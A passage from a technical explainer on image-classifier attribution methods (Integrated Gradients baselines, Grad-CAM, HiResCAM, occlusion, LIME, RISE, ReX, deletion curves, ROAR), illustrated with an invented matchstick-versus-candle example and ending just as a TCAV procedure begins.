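| Black | 2 × (0.9 − 0) = 1.8 | 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6 |
| White | 2 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.2 | 2 × (0.3 − 1) = −1.4 |

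A program that ignores signs would highlight the flame on one map and the stick on the other. Both maps are correct, because the bright flame raised the score most compared with a black image, and the dark stick lowered it most compared with a white image.

Every single-colour baseline gives zero attribution to pixels of its own colour. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore examined several alternatives, each of which has its own problems.

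| Baseline | What stands for "nothing there" | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | the image whose pixel values differ most from the photograph | contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| Blurred copy | the photograph without fine detail | favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | a random value for each pixel | some pixels match the photograph by chance |
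| Gaussian noise | the photograph with random noise added | some pixels match by chance here too |
| Training photographs | other photographs, averaging the results | needs more samples to settle |

In a photograph of a match, the blurred baseline would probably give more weight to the sharp edges of the stick than to the smooth glow of the flame. Averaging over many noise images reduces the effect of noise pixels that happen to match the photograph, but someone still has to choose what kind of noise to use.

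Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by removing the pixels with the highest attributions from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Uniform noise and training photographs did best. The blurred baseline did equally well when the removed pixels were blurred, which suggests that baselines do better on this test when they resemble whatever replaces the pixels. Similarly, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for linear models, replacing pixels with random noise instead of zeros changes which attribution methods get the best possible score. Sturmfels and colleagues conclude that no baseline is clearly the best.

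### Adding a constant to every pixel

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how easily a baseline can change by accident. They built two networks that classify handwritten digits in the same way. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1. The other takes the same digits with 1 subtracted from every value, and an adjustment in its first layer cancels the subtraction:

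$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{T} m$$

Here $m$ is the shift of −1 for every pixel, $w$ holds the first-layer weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the constants that the two networks add. For every digit, the two networks give the same output and the same plain gradient. But Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives them different heatmaps, and so does multiplying the gradient by the pixel values.

Kindermans and colleagues call such methods unreliable, but it may be more accurate to say that the baseline has changed. Zero means black on the scale from 0 to 1 and white on the scale from −1 to 0, so the heatmaps differ for the same reason as the two rows for the invented match. When the researchers used the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline, the maps agreed.

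That rule fails for other shifts. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every digit and adjusted the network to cancel it, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for all the baselines they tried. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would have prevented this, because the difference $x - x'$ would have stayed the same. In practice, the risk comes from preprocessing. Many classifiers subtract the average colour of the training photographs before the first layer, so a baseline of zeros inserted after that step is a greyish image, not a black one.

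### Attempts to remove or stabilise the choice

According to *FRInGe* (2026), earlier remedies mostly average over several baselines, construct sets of them, or give some more weight than others. Averaging normally takes extra computation, but *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) replaces the random samples with a single weighted integral that needs no more computation than the standard method. This makes the result more stable, but an average still depends on which baselines it includes.

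*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the path instead of the baseline. It compares its method with ordinary Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients, which changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. The scores below measure faithfulness on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 network, and higher is better.

| Method | Zero baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy |
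|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral method varies least, but its large lead over ordinary Integrated Gradients almost disappears with a blurred baseline. A better baseline therefore gives much of the same benefit as the new path.

Henry, Ruget and colleagues try to avoid using a baseline in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026). Their method starts from the photograph and tests small random changes to all the pixels at once. It moves in whichever direction lowers the network's confidence and stops when confidence falls below 1%. At each step it scales the gradient map so that its total equals the fall in confidence. The heatmap is the sum of these scaled maps.

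The new method had mixed results on a test that reveals pixels in order of heat. It scored 0.60 on ResNet-50 against 0.53 for Integrated Gradients, but 0.75 against 0.76 on a vision transformer. The method also still uses a comparison image, although nobody chooses it. This image is the speckled copy at the end of the path, which people can recognise but the network can't, and the heatmap explains the fall in confidence between the photograph and that copy. For one photograph of a goldfish, different random paths ended at images that the network labelled as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead.

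Myana and colleagues keep the black baseline and change how the method divides the rise in the score at each step. The share of pixel $i$ depends on its squared gradient $g_i^2$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

A larger $\tau$ makes the shares more even, which reduces noise in the gradients. The recommended value is $\tau = 3$. Across eleven networks, the maps were on average about 47 times more stable under small changes to the photograph than those of the next-best method, but the average lead on the faithfulness tests was only 0.44%.

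The formula doesn't multiply by the difference from the baseline, so a black match head can now receive heat. But so can parts that don't affect the score, because a gradient of zero still gives a positive weight. If we added a background with no effect on the score to the invented network $\min(\text{flame} + \text{stick},\, 1)$, the shares would be 0.37 for the flame, 0.37 for the stick and 0.26 for the background. A map that spreads heat this evenly will be stable anyway, so the 47-fold improvement is only weak evidence that the map is more faithful.

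Choosing a baseline that fits the question may be more useful than looking for a neutral one. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) does this for microscope slides of tumours by drawing the baseline from slides without tumours. If the question is why a classifier labelled a photograph a matchstick and not a candle, the equivalent baseline would come from photographs of candles.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

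Methods based on feature maps produce a much coarser heatmap, but they start from patterns the network has already detected. The best known is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed for convolutional networks. It uses the last convolutional layer because that layer responds to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still records roughly where they are.

Let $A_{j,u}$ be the value of feature map $j$ at cell $u$, and $Z$ the number of cells in the map. The program computes the gradient of the class score for every cell, averages these gradients over each map, and uses the average as the weight of the whole map:

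$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_u \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{j,u}}, \qquad L_u = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_j \beta_j A_{j,u}\Bigr)$$

Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid of values $L_u$ to the size of the photograph. Taking the maximum with zero removes negative values, which Selvaraju and colleagues say probably belong to other classes. A Grad-CAM map for matchstick therefore can't show whether any part of the photograph counted against the label.

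Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified an error in the averaging. The rest of the network may treat the same pattern differently depending on where it appears, and one weight per map can't represent that. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

$$H_u = \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{j,u}}\,A_{j,u}$$

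An invented network with one feature map and two cells shows the difference.

| Invented example | Flame | Stick |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient of the matchstick score | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient 1) | 3 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 2 |

The matchstick score is 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, all of it from the stick. Grad-CAM still makes the flame three times as hot as the stick, because the pattern is stronger in the flame. HiResCAM assigns the whole score to the stick.

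Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which cells raise the score if a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. In their experiments on ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM maps were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM maps. Sometimes they were too small, and one made it look as if a network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone when it had also used other parts of the photograph.

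The error doesn't arise at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. The network averages each of that layer's feature maps, so every cell in a map has the same gradient, $w_{c,j}/49$, and averaging the gradients changes nothing. At this layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same map, apart from the scale and the removal of negative values. They also match CAM, an older method that works only for networks of this design.

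### Heat in a part of the image the network can't use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM and related methods on a network that could not use the bottom of the image. The network was a version of VGG16, a convolutional network that ends in several fully connected layers. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and during training the researchers held at zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. They traced the connections back to the image and established that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the photograph, could not affect any class score. The network still had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

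They then made 100 images by joining the upper part of one animal photograph to the bottom strip of another from the same class. They used an image generator to make another 100, each showing one animal stacked on top of another. A correct heatmap would leave the bottom strip dark. The table shows the heat in the strip as a percentage of the heat in the whole map, with each measured as the square root of the sum of squared values.

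| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures are average amounts of heat in the strip, not the proportion of maps with heat there. A uniform map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the part of the image that the network could use. But it still put substantial heat where there could be no evidence, even though it passes the usual tests that randomise a network's weights. If the strip contained a flame, a Grad-CAM user could easily conclude that the flame had helped to produce the label.

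HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient is zero in every disconnected cell. However, HiResCAM is accurate only about cells in the feature map, and a cell doesn't correspond exactly to the patch of photograph beneath it. In this experiment, the nine disconnected rows cover the bottom 144 rows of the photograph once the program enlarges the map, but only the bottom 54 rows of pixels have no influence on the label. The connected cells above them still take in information from the about 90 rows of pixels in between, so those pixels can affect the label even though they get almost no heat.

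### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then repeats the process until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the part of the score already assigned to $j$. For example, if a flame detector contributes 4 of the 7 points in a matchstick score and a stick detector contributes the other 3, the program assigns each detector the points it contributed. It then divides the flame detector's 4 points among the units that activated it.

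Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with the same output for every possible image can get different heatmaps, because the result depends on how each network carries out its calculation. Gradients and Integrated Gradients don't have this problem. Kindermans and colleagues show that the basic rule also implicitly uses a baseline of zero, and its heatmaps changed when they shifted the pixel values of the digit images.

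### Choosing a method and reporting its settings

The choice of method depends on the network's design as well as the question. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at the last layer is a good place to start because, before it removes negative values, it divides the score exactly among the grid cells. But the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph, and the head of a match and the base of its flame may fall in the same cell. Integrated Gradients can separate them, but it requires choosing a baseline.

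Integrated Gradients also works on vision transformers. Cell-based maps are harder to interpret in these models because the patches exchange information in every layer, so the numbers at one position may reflect another part of the photograph. Relevance propagation needs special rules for these exchanges, and Myana and colleagues list several recent methods that provide such rules or adjust the gradients.

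| Question | Method | Settings that can change the map |
|---|---|---|
| Where would a slight change affect the score most? | plain gradient or SmoothGrad | noise level, number of copies |
| How much did each pixel add, compared with a reference image? | Integrated Gradients | baseline, path, number of steps |
| Which areas of a convolutional feature map raised the score? | HiResCAM, or Grad-CAM if the network averages its last maps | layer, treatment of negative values |
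| How does the score divide as it passes back through the layers? | relevance propagation | rule for each type of layer |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Besides the settings in the table, it covers the exact output being explained, the size of the units that receive numbers, and whether the program smoothed the values, clipped them or removed their signs. It also includes the method's known weaknesses and the results of at least one randomisation test, one faithfulness test and one stability test.

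Their example for ResNet-50 specifies the class score before the softmax, a baseline image with a blur width of 30 pixels, a straight path and 200 steps. They consider a baseline of zeros almost always wrong for images, but the study they cite for this, by Sturmfels and colleagues, makes a weaker claim. Henry and colleagues and Myana and colleagues both still used a black baseline in 2026.

A heatmap of absolute values does not show whether a part of the image counts for or against a class. In the earlier invented comparison of a matchstick with a candle, the flame counted −1 and the stick +3. Such a heatmap would colour both as evidence for "matchstick", although the flame made "candle" more likely.

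## Covering parts of the image and measuring the change

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier uses the flame is to cover it and run the classifier again. The tester records the class scores for the original photograph, then with only the flame covered, with only the stick covered, and with both covered. The last test is needed because a network that accepts either part would otherwise seem to use neither, since its score drops only when both are covered.

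Most masking methods need only the network's outputs, so they also work on commercial systems whose weights are secret. They differ in which parts of the image they cover and what they replace them with.

### Sliding a patch across the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, automated the test by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the network's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the label changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. The most active feature map therefore may not be the one that matters most for the label.

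*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives a formula for turning these measurements into a heatmap:

$$H_i = \sum_k (1 - M_{k,i})\left(1 - \frac{p_k}{p}\right)$$

Here $M_{k,i}$ is 0 if mask $k$ hides pixel $i$ and 1 if it doesn't, $p$ is the original probability of the class, and $p_k$ is its probability with mask $k$ applied. Each pixel's value combines the relative drops in probability from all the masks that hid it, and the program then scales the map so that its values add up to 1.

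Probabilities can be misleading here. In the earlier invented example where covering the stick raised only the candle score, the formula would add about 0.42 to every pixel of the stick. Recording the class scores as well avoids this mistake.

The size of the patch also affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and found 35 pixels a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, moving a 35-pixel square in steps of 7 pixels means running the network 784 times. A square of this size might hide a small flame completely but only a short piece of the stick, and the remaining wood could keep the score up. The flame would then look more important only because it is compact.

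### Hiding random combinations

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, hides several parts at once. A separate program first divides the photograph into segments of similar colour and texture. LIME then makes many copies of the photograph, often 1,000, with a random selection of segments hidden in each, and runs the network on all of them. Finally, it looks for a weighted sum of the visible segments that comes as close as possible to the network's outputs:

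$$\min_{w}\ \sum_k \pi_k\Bigl(f(z_k) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_{k,j}\Bigr)^2$$

In this formula, $z_{k,j}$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible in copy $k$ and 0 if hidden, $f(z_k)$ is the network's output for that copy, and $\pi_k$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weight $w_j$ becomes the heat of segment $j$.

Like Integrated Gradients, LIME can't show whether a network needs both parts or accepts either. If all four combinations of flame and stick count equally, each part gets a weight of 0.5 in both cases. LIME also never splits a segment, as Chockler and colleagues point out, so it can't separate the flame from the match head if the segmentation joins them.

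The random copies also make LIME's explanations vary from one run to the next. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs of cats. On average, only 68% of the segments that appeared in any of the ten explanations appeared in all of them. Removing the segments that LIME ranked highest changed the label in 49% of cases.

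RISE, a method from 2018, does without segments. It covers the photograph with random masks and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that left it visible:

$$H_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x \odot M)\mid M_i = 1\bigr]$$

In the invented model, the flame adds 4 to the matchstick score and the stick adds 3. If the masks hide each part half the time, RISE gives the flame (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5 and the stick (7 + 3)/2 = 5. A background patch that doesn't affect the score still gets 3.5, the average over all four combinations of hidden and visible parts. So only the differences between values in a RISE map are meaningful.

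### Searching for the best mask

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed in 2017 to calculate the mask instead of sampling it. Each pixel gets a mask value $m_i$ between 0 (replaced by the fill) and 1 (left as it was), and the program looks for the mask that minimises

$$s_c\bigl(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot \hat x\bigr) + \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i)$$

where $\hat x$ is the fill image, $s_c$ is the score of class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets a price for hiding pixels. The program calculates how the total would change with each mask value, adjusts the values slightly, and repeats this until the total stops falling. The result is a small region whose removal does a lot of damage to the score. A reversed version looks for a small region that keeps the score high when everything else is fill. Roughly speaking, the first version searches for a necessary set and the second for a sufficient one.

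Such a search may find a detailed mask that lowers the score by creating a pattern that confuses the network, without covering what the network used. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) compares the process to searching for adversarial images, in which tiny changes fool a network. To avoid this problem, researchers usually optimise a coarse mask, enlarge it, and penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring values. Another remedy is to require that the hidden region also produce the label when shown by itself.

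Researchers applied a method with this extra requirement to a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The heatmap highlighted a printed character in the corner of the picture, whereas Grad-CAM had highlighted only the chest. The researchers then confirmed that the character alone was enough for the network to classify some patients as infected.

Vermeire and Martens use a program that removes the segment that lowers the score most, then tries removing each of the others as well, and continues until the label changes. For a photograph of a chihuahua, removing two segments near the nose changed the label to "French bulldog". A second version searches for a change to a chosen label, which makes it useful for explaining mistakes. For a photograph of a beacon that the network had labelled a missile, it removed clouds that looked like an exhaust plume. For a photograph of a match, someone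 could choose "candle" or "nail" as the target and see which segments must be removed.

### How ReX finds a small sufficient set

ReX, the program that Chockler and colleagues built to find small sufficient sets, works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph at random into four rectangles and test every combination of visible rectangles, 15 in all including the full photograph.
2. Find the smallest combination that keeps the label. If it contains $n$ rectangles, each of them gets a responsibility of $1/n$.
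3. Divide each of those rectangles into four and test again, keeping the others in the combination visible. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all have the same responsibility.
4. Repeat the whole process from 20 random starting divisions and average the results for each pixel.
5. Starting from a fully masked image, uncover pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

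Each final set is known to be sufficient because the program has tested it on the network, but it may not be minimal, since the order of the pixels is only an estimate. On ImageNet photographs, the sets covered an average of 3.3% of the image for ResNet-50, 2.9% for ConvNeXt (a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers) and 16.9% for a vision transformer.

Chockler and colleagues also added black patches to photographs in places where the patches didn't change the label. With ResNet-50, 97% of the pixels in ReX's sets lay outside the patches, compared with 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM.

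### What to put in place of the flame

All these methods have to replace the hidden pixels with something, and the replacement can itself change the score. A grey square over the flame hides the flame, but it also adds something networks have seen in few photographs, so a drop in the matchstick score may come from the square. This effect can be very large. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, cite an experiment that removed a random half of each ImageNet photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while the transformer DeiT-S still got 70% right. The gaps themselves probably disrupted ResNet-50, as it is unlikely that nearly every photograph had lost the evidence for its label.

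Each simple fill has a weakness with a burning match. Black hardly changes a burnt match head or a dark background. Blur removes fine detail but leaves the flame as a bright orange patch. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the blur in some earlier studies was too weak to remove the evidence, and recommends checking that the network's confidence is close to zero when the whole photograph is blurred. Random pixels are less likely to resemble a real object, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), but they add their own texture.

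A grey patch cut exactly to the shape of a flame can also reveal the flame by its outline, so a looser outline is safer. Even a patch that covers the whole flame leaves its glow on the stick. If the matchstick score stays high, the network may be using the glow, in which case the test would wrongly suggest that it ignores fire.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use an image generator to fill the gap with something that fits the surroundings. If $r$ is the hidden region and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the photograph, they estimate the probability of class $c$ without $r$ by averaging over the generator's proposals $\hat x_r$:

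$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat x_r \sim p_G(\hat x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[p(c\mid x_{\setminus r}, \hat x_r)\bigr]$$

They compared six ways of filling the covered pixels: the average colour of the training photographs, blur, random colours, the average of nearby pixels, and two generators. On 1,971 photographs, heatmaps made with the stronger generator had the smallest share of their highlighted area outside the box around the object. This is weak evidence, because a network may use the background. In a better test on 1,533 photographs, they replaced pixels in order of heat, starting with the hottest, and counted how many it took to lower the score. The same generator did best. It had an advantage because it also supplied the replacement pixels, but the heatmaps made with the other generator and with nearby pixels also beat those made with the average training colour,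 blur and random colours.

Covering part of the image with a generated fill measures something slightly different from covering it with grey. Given a glowing stick against a dark background, a generator may well draw another flame. In the invented model, covering the flame should lower the matchstick score from 7 to 3. If the generator redraws the flame in 80% of its fills, the average score is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, and the flame appears to contribute only 0.8. That figure correctly reflects how little the flame adds to what can be inferred from the rest of the photograph, but it greatly understates how much the network uses the flame. The tester therefore has to look at the fills and discard any that contain fire.

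### Editing the whole photograph

Newer generators can change the entire image. In *Looking in the Mirror* (2025), Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues start from the classifier's own final features. If $w$ and $b$ are the differences between the weights and constants of the two classes, the boundary between matchstick and candle lies where $w^{\top}z + b = 0$, and the method moves the photograph's features $z$ straight towards it:

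$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^{\top}z+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

At $k = 0.5$ the two classes have equal scores, and at $k = 1$ the class that was originally behind leads by the original margin. A generator trained for this classifier turns each $z_k$ into an image, so the user sees a gradual change from one class to the other.

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise methods that use a separate generator with its own image encoder, because the pictures may look realistic without following the boundaries the classifier has learned. When they rewarded their own generator for staying close to the original photograph, it initially learned to switch the label with changes too small to see, so they had to add another training objective to prevent this.

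A sequence of images from matchstick to candle might show the stick thickening into wax. This would be a good hint about what to test next, but several things usually change together, so the tester can't measure the effect of each one. An image editor that follows written instructions can make a narrower change, such as putting out the match and removing its glow from the wood. The tester still has to compare the original and edited images, because the editor may also have altered the stick or the background.

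### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers also use masking to score heatmaps made by other methods. For a deletion curve, a program removes pixels from the hottest to the coolest and records the probability of the class after each step. For an insertion curve, it starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. With $T$ steps and a probability of $p_t$ after step $t$, the area under either curve is

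$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(p_t + p_{t+1}\right)$$

By the usual standard, a good heatmap has a high insertion area and a low deletion area, since the probability should fall sharply once the important pixels are gone. Chockler and colleagues compared several methods using ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. They divided each curve by the network's original confidence, so an insertion area above 1 means that the network was often more confident about partly restored photographs than about complete ones.

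| Method | Share of photograph needed to keep the label | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Integrated Gradients has the best deletion area but is the worst by both other measures. One likely reason is that its hottest pixels are scattered over the photograph, so removing them damages everything at once. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* similarly warns that a mask can do very well on deletion by altering a few pixels that confuse the network, and treats insertion as a much more important test.

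Chockler and colleagues also object that deletion scores depend on the photograph and the network as well as the map. A photograph of a starfish contained four separate regions that were each sufficient for the label. ReX's map marked all four, so the probability stayed high until the program had removed pixels from all of them, and the deletion area was 0.32. A photograph of a bison with only one such region scored 0.10, although the starfish map was no worse. The objection seems right, but the first column of the table favours ReX because the program was built to find small sufficient sets.

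### Retraining after removal

The deletion curve has the same weakness as the grey square, since the probability may fall because the damaged photographs look strange. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers remove the hottest pixels, say 30%, from every training and test photograph, then train a new network on the damaged photographs and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on photographs with gaps, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the pixels marked by the heatmaps contained information about the class.

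Training so many networks takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to test eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs each, so it used the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in that test, and Integrated Gradients did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split between methods on the same dataset. With Integrated Gradients and two other methods, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

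Part of Grad-CAM's success may come from its smooth maps. In the 2021 experiments, smoothing the maps of the researchers' own method raised its score to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise finds that ROAR consistently favours blurry heatmaps. This may be because a network can guess a few scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not the contents of a large hole. The holes may also help the new network, since their positions can reveal the class, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes.

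The more basic objection is that retraining produces a different network. Suppose the original classifier recognises matches only by their flames, and a correct heatmap marks every flame. After ROAR removes the flames, the new network can learn to recognise the sticks and may be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the correct heatmap a bad score. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant cues are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about which features are informative in the dataset than about a particular model, so it is of little use for finding out what an existing classifier recognises in a match.

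### When a few dots are enough

Masking can also produce explanations that people cannot interpret. Carter and colleagues trained networks that recognised CIFAR-10 photographs from 5% of the pixels. They showed images reduced in this way to four people, who chose the correct class out of ten for 19% of them, compared with about 94% for people who see full photographs. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 reached 90% confidence from an average of 9% of the pixels. These pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

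Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation and attribute it to the data. They trained new networks only on the selected pixels and tested them on pixels from new photographs. One network design reached 92.5% accuracy with either the selected pixels or the full photographs, but only 50% with pixels chosen at random. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% after training on 10% of the pixels, against about 77% for the ordinary version. They conclude that the selected pixels carry real statistical patterns in these image collections, which any network trained for accuracy can exploit.

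This evidence is weaker than it looks because the pixels were selected to support the original network's own prediction. The positions of the dots may therefore reveal that prediction to a new network, as the holes can in ROAR. This would also explain why networks trained on full photographs did badly on each other's dots, while networks trained on the dots did well. The data may still be part of the reason, since even random dots gave five times the accuracy of guessing.

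For the match, it is better to cover and uncover whole parts before trying single pixels. If a search shows that 40 scattered pixels are enough for the network to classify the image as "matchstick", that is a true finding about the network, but it doesn't show whether the network recognises the flame or the stick.

### Several sufficient sets in one photograph

The starfish is not unusual. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a search through 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into a 7 by 7 grid, for minimal sets of patches that gave at least 90% of the original confidence. The program used beam search, which builds up sets step by step and keeps only the most promising ones. In about 80% of the photographs, one such set covered no more than a fifth of the image. About 30% of the photographs had at least two sets that shared no more than one patch,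 so a single heatmap could easily have missed one of them.

Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of search to compare network designs. They also removed patches from each sufficient set one at a time and counted the reduced sets that still gave at least half the original confidence.

| Network | Sufficient sets per photograph | Average size in patches | Reduced sets with at least half the confidence |
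|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50 with newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to copy a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues describe most convolutional networks as disjunctive, meaning that any of several small combinations of patches is enough, but each fails quickly when it loses a patch. Ordinary transformers are more compositional, meaning that they add up evidence from more patches, and their confidence declines gradually as patches are removed. The last column shows this contrast most clearly. The number of sufficient sets is a less reliable guide, because the older ResNet-50 has fewer than either ordinary transformer.

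The difference comes more from how the networks normalise their detectors' outputs than from the choice between convolution and attention, the operation that lets a transformer's patches exchange information. Most convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each detector's output separately, while transformers usually use layer normalisation, which rescales many detectors together. Switching to batch normalisation cut the number of reduced sets by almost 80% in both ConvNeXt and Swin. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few very active detectors can dominate the result when each has its own scale.

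A disjunctive network might accept either the flame or the stick, so covering them one at a time would have little effect. In a compositional network, covering either part might lower the score moderately without changing the label. Recording only the label would not distinguish these two cases.

### A procedure for the matchstick

Agreement between fills is the best protection against being misled by any one of them. Vermeire and Martens repeated their chihuahua test with average colour, random pixels and blur, and the nose was part of the explanation each time. The same approach works for the match:

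1. Draw a loose outline around the flame and another around the stick, and decide beforehand which of them includes the match head. Mark an area of plain background about as large as the flame, to serve as a control.
2. Choose at least three fills, such as grey, strong blur and generated background. Check that the network no longer finds a match when the whole photograph is blurred, and that the generated fills contain no flames.
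3. With each fill, cover the flame, the stick, both, and the control area in turn. Record the label and the scores for matchstick, candle, lighter, torch and nail.
4. Accept a result for the flame or the stick only if all the fills agree on it.

The table shows what might happen with the invented model if the blur were too weak. Each cell gives the matchstick score and the label.

| Covered area (invented results) | Grey | Weak blur | Generated background |
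|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7, matchstick | 7, matchstick | 7, matchstick |
| Flame | 2, nail | 6, matchstick | 3, nail |
| Stick | 3, candle | 4, candle | 4, candle |
| Both | −1, other | 3, candle | 0, other |
| Control area | 6, matchstick | 7, matchstick | 7, matchstick |

Covering the stick changes the label to "candle" with every fill, so the network needs the stick to tell this match from a candle. The results for the flame depend on the fill. With both parts blurred, the label is still "candle", which suggests that the network still recognises the blurred flame and that the blur should be stronger. The other two fills differ because a grey patch lowers the matchstick score by 1 even on the control area of plain background. Only 4 of the 5 points lost when a grey patch covers the flame are therefore due to the flame, the same as with the generated background. If a stronger blur also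 changes the label to "nail", the network needs the flame as well. If it doesn't, the tester needs real photographs of the same match, lit and unlit.

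## Finding which concepts the model uses and how much each one counts

Covering the flame shows whether that region matters, but not whether the network detected the fire, the orange colour or the brightness. Concept-based methods try to separate these properties by examining the network's activations, which are the numbers its detectors produce for a photograph. The activations at any layer form a long list, and a concept vector is a direction in the space of such lists. If a vector stands for "flame", moving the activations along it should have the same effect as making the photograph more flame-like.

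With such a vector, someone can measure how strongly the concept is present in a photograph and how much the matchstick score depends on it. But "depends" has several meanings, as it does for heatmaps, and two methods can assign quite different importance to the same concept.

### Testing a concept the user supplies

Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in 2018. To test whether flames matter for the matchstick class, the user would do the following:

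1. Collect about 30 photographs of flames and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and record the activations.
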